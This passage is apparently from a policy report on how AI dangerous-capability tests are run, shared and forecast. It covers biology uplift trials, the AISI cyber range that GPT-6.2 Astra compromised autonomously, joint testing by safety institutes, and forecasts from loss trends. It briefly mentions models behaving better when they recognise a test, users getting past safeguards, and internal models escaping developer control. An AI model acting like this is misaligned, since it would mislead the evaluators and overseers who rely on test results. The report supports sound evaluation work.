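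Someone trying to break into a computer can usually try again after failing. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of twenty attempts will work. Someone who must complete twenty steps without a mistake needs a model that is almost always right, since even 98 percent reliability at each step gives only a 67 percent chance of finishing. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Kelly and colleagues found that about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, where trying again would not help. They kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy tasks in general.

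A score also depends on how the testers run the model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had more time to reason, its success rate on sixteen correct answers rose from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. A tester who used only the faster setting would have underestimated it. Testers can always try another setting, prompt or tool, so more testing can show that a model is more capable than previously known, but it can't establish the limit of what the model can do. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and repeating the test doesn't correct for that.

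### From an ability to help in the laboratory

High scores on biology tests may do little to establish whether a model is dangerous. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab.

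Developers had relied on low scores in such tests to help rule out danger. A model that can't answer questions about growing a virus probably can't teach anyone to grow one. But a model that answers them well may still be a poor teacher, so a pass is much weaker evidence of danger than a failure is of safety. Anthropic (2026) called the resulting position a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained a revision of its safety policy in February. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but these tests don't support a strong case that it is high either.

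A more direct approach is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. On computer-based tasks the uplift is large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

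Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions for tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

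The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Almost nobody did.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group had four successes and the other group had five, which is no evidence that AI made people worse, and there are signs that it helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, although chance can't quite be ruled out. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74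 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

Models that outscore virologists helped novices so little partly because the novices couldn't tell when the models were wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and AI users requested the right materials no more often than participants without AI. Skilled users can catch such mistakes. OpenAI, working with a biosecurity start-up, had its GPT-5 model improve a method for the same general kind of task over several rounds of real experiments. Those experiments tested the model's ideas in a working laboratory rather than its ability to guide a beginner.

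Much laboratory work also depends on physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many participants made limited use of what they had, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Practice with AI might have improved their results, but people who used it more were not noticeably better at growing cells.

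### What a better trial could fix

A larger trial would narrow the estimate. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. For an 80 percent chance, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. METR gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. Even at the trial's actual size, its results make an increase that large very unlikely for the models its participants used.

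Those models were soon out of date. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for about the last two weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Anthropic reports the same problem with an extensive wet-lab trial it supported, noting that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Adding participants makes the estimate for an old model more precise but doesn't show how much a new one would help.

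METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests' scores mean. If models with a certain score gave little uplift in several trials, a similar score for a new model would be more reassuring than it is now. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, comparable to creating some leading written tests, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR considers finding such people a bigger obstacle than money. It also recognises that the plan depends on being able to correct a mistake after release. A company can do this by adding safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

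More frequent trials with novices would still leave out other dangerous users. Experts know more and can better judge a model's advice, so AI might help them in ways it can't help beginners. METR also wants trials with teams of experts, but these are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to design something new.

### When the model can do the whole task itself

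An AI model can attack a computer network directly, but it needs equipment or people to grow cells in a dish. Testers can therefore let the model attempt an entire attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. This largely removes the uncertainty about whether a person could use the model's ability.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and received no instructions beyond that goal.

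OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

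The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 75 percent. The test was also fast enough to inform a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Eight weeks of laboratory work in biology produced a much less certain answer.

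The test conditions differed from those of a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI also turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, roughly as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services, but that doesn't clearly make it easier to attack, since it offers fewer ways in.

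The lack of internet access may also have held the models back, and Zorz notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). With more time or different prompting, GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded where it failed.

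AISI can remove some of these doubts with better ranges. It plans to test separately how models do from outside the network and from an existing foothold. It could also add active defenders, although it would be unclear how closely simulated defenders resemble real ones. These improvements are much easier to make than it is to run a laboratory trial that keeps pace with new models.

Measuring how far a model has moved towards danger is harder. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy is significantly harder, but AISI can't quantify the difference. One model failed every run and the next passed every run, so the test shows that models crossed some level of ability between July and November, but not how far past it the newer ones are.

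Tests with several levels of difficulty give more detail, but their results can still be hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy security challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the elite challenges, the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 percent of the first three categories, so the labels were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for the models. GPT-6 Astra looks nearly unstoppable in Zero Energy and clearly limited on the elite challenges. A developer could play down its model's abilities, or a rival could exaggerate them, by choosing which test to use.

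### From help to harm

Even a perfect measure of uplift would leave most of the expected harm unexplained. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and supplies, and their participants did separate tasks rather than one complete project. A real attacker would have to get a laboratory and supplies, combine the tasks into one project, avoid detection, and then use the result to hurt people. AI might help with those steps more than with laboratory work, or less.

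In the earlier example, 1,000 criminal attempts a year cause an expected $100 million in harm. If an attacker's chance of success changed by the same factor as a novice's success on a typical laboratory task, the trial's 95 percent range would put expected harm between $74 million and $262 million. The range for computer-based tasks would put it between $263 million and $687 million. These ranges do not overlap, so the choice of study matters more than the statistical error in either one. Both calculations assume that the number of attempts stays at 1,000, which a test of a model's abilities cannot verify.

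The laboratory trial and the Zero Energy tests both ran without safeguards, which is sensible for finding out what a model could do if someone got past them. But expected harm also depends on how often people get past them, which is another unknown. In the study Zhang describes, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm despite the safeguards. Testers can measure how well safeguards resist attack, but a good result may not last once many more people are trying to defeat them.

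### How close tests come to the necessary precision

The experimental groups that responded well to information about the threshold knew it to within about 3 to 10 percent. Biology tests are far less precise. Their range for uplift in the laboratory runs from 48 percent below the central estimate to 85 percent above it, and uplift is only one part of the calculation. The estimate also describes models from mid-2025.

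Cyber tests can be precise about the narrower question of whether a model has a specific capability. One criterion for the "Critical" capability threshold in OpenAI's policy is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the threshold. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want fewer restrictions, so it evidently believes the model is safe enough under those conditions. If OpenAI is right, a protected model becomes dangerous only at some point beyond the policy's capability threshold. The range test can't show whether OpenAI is right, because AISI ran it without the protections.

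Tests can still help by making some thresholds seem more likely than others. METR reports that the laboratory trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. In cyber, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of model ability during 2026. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on where danger begins in cyber than in biology, where the evidence is weaker and arrives later. But an engineered pandemic could do far more damage than most cyberattacks. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, cooperation can withstand wider uncertainty when the potential loss is larger, so cooperation isn't necessarily easier in cyber, despite the better evidence.

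## How developers and states pool test results

One tester's results leave a lot of doubt about how capable a model is, and even more about where danger begins. Developers and governments can reduce some of that doubt by combining their results. They already do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who sees the results and how soon.

| Channel | Who tests | Who sees the results | When | Can people compare results? |
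|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises by government institutes | Institutes from up to ten members | Everyone, though some models are unnamed | Weeks to months after testing | Largely, because testers agree on methods |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 | Each company | Everyone | After the models' release | Partly, because each company chose its own tests |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Not public | Not public |
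| Access agreements with governments | US and British institutes | The developer, parts of government and sometimes the public | Often before release | Rarely |
| EU and US state rules | Developers, sometimes with outside help | Regulators, with summaries for the public | Around the time of release | Rarely |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody, since experts review existing evidence | Everyone | About once a year | Only if the original studies allow it |

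### Three institutes test the same model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator at the same time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

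The network's first joint exercise tested whether different institutes would get the same results from the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Their scores on school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, although all three used the same general method (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how much space it gave the model to reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American score of 96.4 and the British score of 94.8.

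On a reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The model scored 73.3 with the British institute's basic instructions and 77.5 with the Singaporean institute's, which added four worked examples. It scored 82.7 with the American institute, which asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The British and American institutes reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so chance explains almost none of the 9.4-point gap between their scores. A government that saw only its own institute's score and margin of error would have been far too confident in that score.

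The institutes found the cause of their disagreement on the maths test within weeks once they could read one another's code, which is encouraging. But they used harmless tests and a model they could all run themselves. Institutes will find it harder to be so open about tests for biological or chemical weapons. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive test questions and details of how to get past safeguards.

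### The exercises since then

A second exercise in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and safety in different languages. The third and largest, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on public sets of hacking challenges, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They began with identical settings and ten attempts per task, then each varied something different. Most of the changes had little effect on these models' results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task, for example, produced almost no extra successes. Bugs in the simulated computers were a bigger problem. The models ran into them on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the bugs may have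 lowered their scores.

The other part of the exercise tested agents in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers then checked the verdicts. The reviewers disagreed with one model about 23 percent of the time and with the other about 28 percent. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the reviewers.

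In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for later joint exercises and found none that the network had published. The full report on the July 2025 exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), came out in January 2026 and focuses on testing methods rather than what the models could do. The network has since turned to written guidance, starting with NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which accompanied a July meeting in Seoul and advises testers on making their results comparable. In February the members had agreed on principles such as transparency and reproducibility but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

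Joint exercises also involve fewer independent tests than their lists of participants suggest. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some others ran variations. Kenya and Canada contributed translations, reviews and analysis, and Kenya also wrote new tasks, but there is no record that either ran a model in any of the three exercises. A result that ten governments endorse may therefore be based on tests by two or three.

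### Why more testers can be wrong together

Random errors tend to cancel out when testers average their results, but an error that all of them share does not. Suppose a model can really complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Each institute's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. All the institutes also use the same faulty software, which costs the model 15 points, so their scores cluster around 45. If n institutes average their scores, the typical error is

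√(b² + s²/n)

where b is the shared bias of 15 points and s is the random error of 10.

| Institutes | 95 percent range if the average is 45 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 65 | 18.0 points |
| 4 | 35 to 55 | 15.8 points |
| 25 | 41 to 49 | 15.1 points |

The 25 institutes' estimate is barely closer to the truth than a single institute's, but they are much more confident in it. Their range excludes the correct answer, which the single institute's wider range includes. If a developer had promised extra safeguards once a model could complete half the tasks, the 25 institutes would wrongly assure everyone that the model hadn't reached that point. In the threshold games, players with a range this narrow would have good reason to trust one another and contribute, but they would be aiming at the wrong total.

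The bugs in the July 2025 exercise could have this effect, because every institute that ran those tasks would have encountered them. Models that behave better when they recognise a test could also have this effect, because more testers of the same kind would only add more reassuring results. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings. This would give evaluators evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

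Common methods make results easier to compare, but they also spread any flaw in the method to everyone who uses it. In *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, Scale AI, a company that helps developers train and test models, announced a plan with the US institute under which developers could take a test once and share the results with institutes around the world. This would save a great deal of duplicated work, but any mistakes in the test would affect every institute that relied on it. The July 2025 hacking tests were a reasonable compromise, since the institutes all started with the same settings and then tried their own.

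Disagreement between testers can expose errors. Singapore's software problem in 2024 came to light because two other institutes got higher scores. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 signatories asked every frontier company to bring in several independent evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ.

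The highest capability score is usually the best guide to what a model can do, because bugs, poor instructions and tight limits all lower scores. Averaging the scores is therefore often a mistake. The three scores on the 2024 reading test average 77.8, but the American result showed that the model could reach 82.7 with better instructions. Testers still have to check that memorised answers or loopholes didn't inflate the highest score.

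### What companies show one another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse.

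Rivals have a motive to find fault with each other, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more credible than OpenAI's own would have been. But the tests mostly concerned how the models behaved, including whether they made up facts, so they provide little evidence of how close the models were to being able to cause a catastrophe. The companies also ran the tests after releasing the models, too late to affect the decision to release them. Testing earlier would require each company to show a competitor an unfinished product.

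In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could give a developer early warning that a rival's model had reached a dangerous level. The exchanges are confidential, though, so governments and companies outside the forum can't tell how often members give such warnings or how much detail they provide. In its technical guidance, the forum also recommends outside evaluators, who can confirm that a developer's own tests measure the risks well.

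### What governments see before release

Governments have better access to unreleased models than rival companies do. In May 2026 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

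CAISI's testing is probably the most informative channel for the US government, but everyone else learns much less from it. A developer that learns of 40 evaluations doesn't know which of its rivals' models CAISI tested or what the results were. CAISI could provide some of the benefit of visible purchases in the Groningen experiment by naming each model it has tested and the general type of test.

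The White House has moved towards more secrecy. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an order asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release. On 3 August 2026 officials said they had finalised a voluntary framework for these evaluations, but they did not publish it, reveal what it measures or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. The large companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework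 is an incumbent advantage*). Developers that haven't seen the tests can't run them on their own models or judge what it means when a rival's model passes.

Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give AISI its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. By 10 November AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI at least had not cut it off for long. But if developers can choose which models to submit, they may hold back the ones that would cause most concern. An institute that tests only some models can't tell whether reassuring results reflect the whole industry.

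### What the law requires

Legal duties could fill some of these gaps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models, including test results, around the time they put the model on the market. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The paper also notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable.

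California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

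SB 53 goes further than most rules by covering models that a company uses only internally. Such models can help with research, or escape their developer's control, long before customers see them. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the summaries go to the state, not to other developers, and companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish.

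None of these rules requires a common test, so two developers can both obey the law and publish results that nobody can compare. The rules are more useful for establishing that a developer has looked for danger than for comparing its findings with other developers'.

### The encryption weaknesses

A recent discovery shows how developers and governments handle a result that is too dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say they promptly told the US government and then worked with officials on what to disclose and when. The government made its own announcement on 2 December. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

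These discoveries are more persuasive evidence of what AI can do than a high test score. Two companies with different models separately found weaknesses, so a quirk of one company's testing can't explain both results, though the companies don't say whether the weaknesses were the same. Other developers may not be far behind. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

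The discoveries also led both companies to bring forward their switch to newer encryption, which relies on different mathematics. They had planned to switch several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. The switch differs from the experiments in which players contributed more after a precise warning, because a company that replaces its own vulnerable encryption mostly protects itself and so has little temptation to free ride. If a finding showed that all developers needed to slow down, that would be a much harder test of cooperation.

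Withholding the methods was probably right, since publication could help attackers before others have upgraded their systems, but it makes the discovery harder to interpret. In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes in detail two new attacks that did not affect systems in use. One breaks HAWK, a digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check this attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The other, a faster attack on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher, is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts may still have to confirm that it proves the right claim.

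In December, outsiders had only official descriptions, which were hard to reconcile. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but outsiders could not check this.

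Close allies learned more. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that US officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Other governments had to take the companies and their allies at their word. A government that distrusts the United States might suspect exaggeration or conclude that American agencies have a new way to read its messages.

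Independent auditors might reduce this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many details about AI systems should stay confidential and proposes that experts review them privately and publish their conclusions, as auditors do in other industries. This would work for trade secrets if both sides trust the auditor, but it would be harder for discoveries with military value because a government is unlikely to let a rival's experts examine them.

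### China and the Manchester Compact

China is not a member of the institutes' network, so it takes no part in the joint exercises. Outsiders can still test many Chinese models, because the developers let anyone download them. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 without needing an agreement. Outsiders can't do this with models that Chinese companies keep private, and Chinese testers can't download the leading American models.

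The International AI Safety Report includes China, which nominated an adviser for the first edition in January 2025. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries contributed to the latest edition, according to *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. They concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder. The report gives governments a common account of the published evidence, which may help them agree that a danger exists. But it contains no confidential results, and an annual report can't keep up with models released every few months.

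On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could matter most to governments that can't run their own tests.

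The proposal doesn't yet specify which results developers would share, who would receive them or what would happen if a developer refused. It also faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow negotiations could therefore delay domestic rules.

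A limited agreement would be easier to reach. Each country could confirm that independent experts had tested its leading models, including those used internally, and state which dangers the tests covered. The countries would first have to agree on a minimum standard for the tests.

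## Capability forecasts as advance notice

Even if developers and governments share test results widely, a test can find a capability only in a model that already has it. That can be too late because safeguards have a lead time, the period between deciding on a safeguard and having it work. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and a test finds the dangerous capability on the day the developer finishes the model. The developer must then either delay the release by nine months or release the model without the safeguard. With an accurate forecast nine months earlier, the developer could have had the safeguard ready when it finished the model.

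### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to plot past scores against time and extend the line. Single benchmarks work poorly for this because models soon reach the top score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has been rising by 16.6 points a year (Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, 2026).

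Projecting that rate forward from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a score of about 159.5 for early March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro came out and scored 158.6. Epoch apparently fitted its trend to some of the same scores, so the match shows steady progress rather than a successful forecast. The scores are also uncertain. The range for GPT-5.2 Pro is 153 to 157, which is about three months of progress.

Steady trends can break. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous commentator, points out that the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Extending the old trend for another year would have produced a forecast about eight points too low. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so a forecast for the whole industry can miss a company that is about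 to pull ahead.

Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, a programming test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training models for those conditions. A forecaster concerned about a particular danger therefore needs a trend from tests that resemble that danger.

METR extrapolates a different trend, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its testers estimate how long each software task takes a human expert, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, an example METR's David Rein discusses in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). METR predicted that the horizon would double every seven months. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, several leading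 models up to late 2025 reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. That is a good record, but the errors all left people with less time than they expected.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies the same method to hacking. The horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The best models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts a little over three hours. Reaching a 24-hour horizon would take three more doublings, or 29 months at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one.

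The test settings matter almost as much as the choice of rate. When the testers let GPT-5.3 Codex generate far more text on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the faster rate, that increase equals ten months of progress, so a forecaster who used the lower figure could overestimate the time defenders have by that much.

### Predicting from training loss

Developers can also forecast from the loss, which they measure during training. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how well it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of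 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 and 25 percent gives 1.39, so lower is better. Researchers average this value over every piece of a long text and call the result the loss, or log-perplexity.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, as the podcast CoRecursive recounts. For computing power C, this means

loss = a × C^(−α)

where a and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. A developer can fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

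Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. If that cut is 10 percent, the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and then to 0.81, so the second improvement is smaller than the first. If computing power grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

Pretraining loss across OpenAI's models recently began to fall much faster. On 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist published its record of this loss, partly to give developers a possible basis for shared limits (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and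 by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Extending the old line from February to November would have given a fall in loss of about 0.017. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Loss fell between four and ten times as fast as before, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

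The next forecast depends on why the trend broke. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, an outsider who followed the company closely might have expected a jump, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, in which case the fast pace could continue. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may instead be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of unseen data was small.

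Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can greatly increase its abilities while barely changing the loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their index scores as 127 and 149. That gap equals about 16 months of progress at the recent rate.

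Ivanov used 19 models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among models with the same loss, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. A forecast based only on loss would have missed about half the progress (95 percent range 35 to 75 percent). The pattern may differ for models that companies keep private.

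A faster fall in loss doesn't always bring a faster rise in scores either. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a break to match OpenAI's. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while solving a problem, which can raise scores when loss has hardly changed. The tests may also be part of the problem, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

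### Asking experts and forecasters

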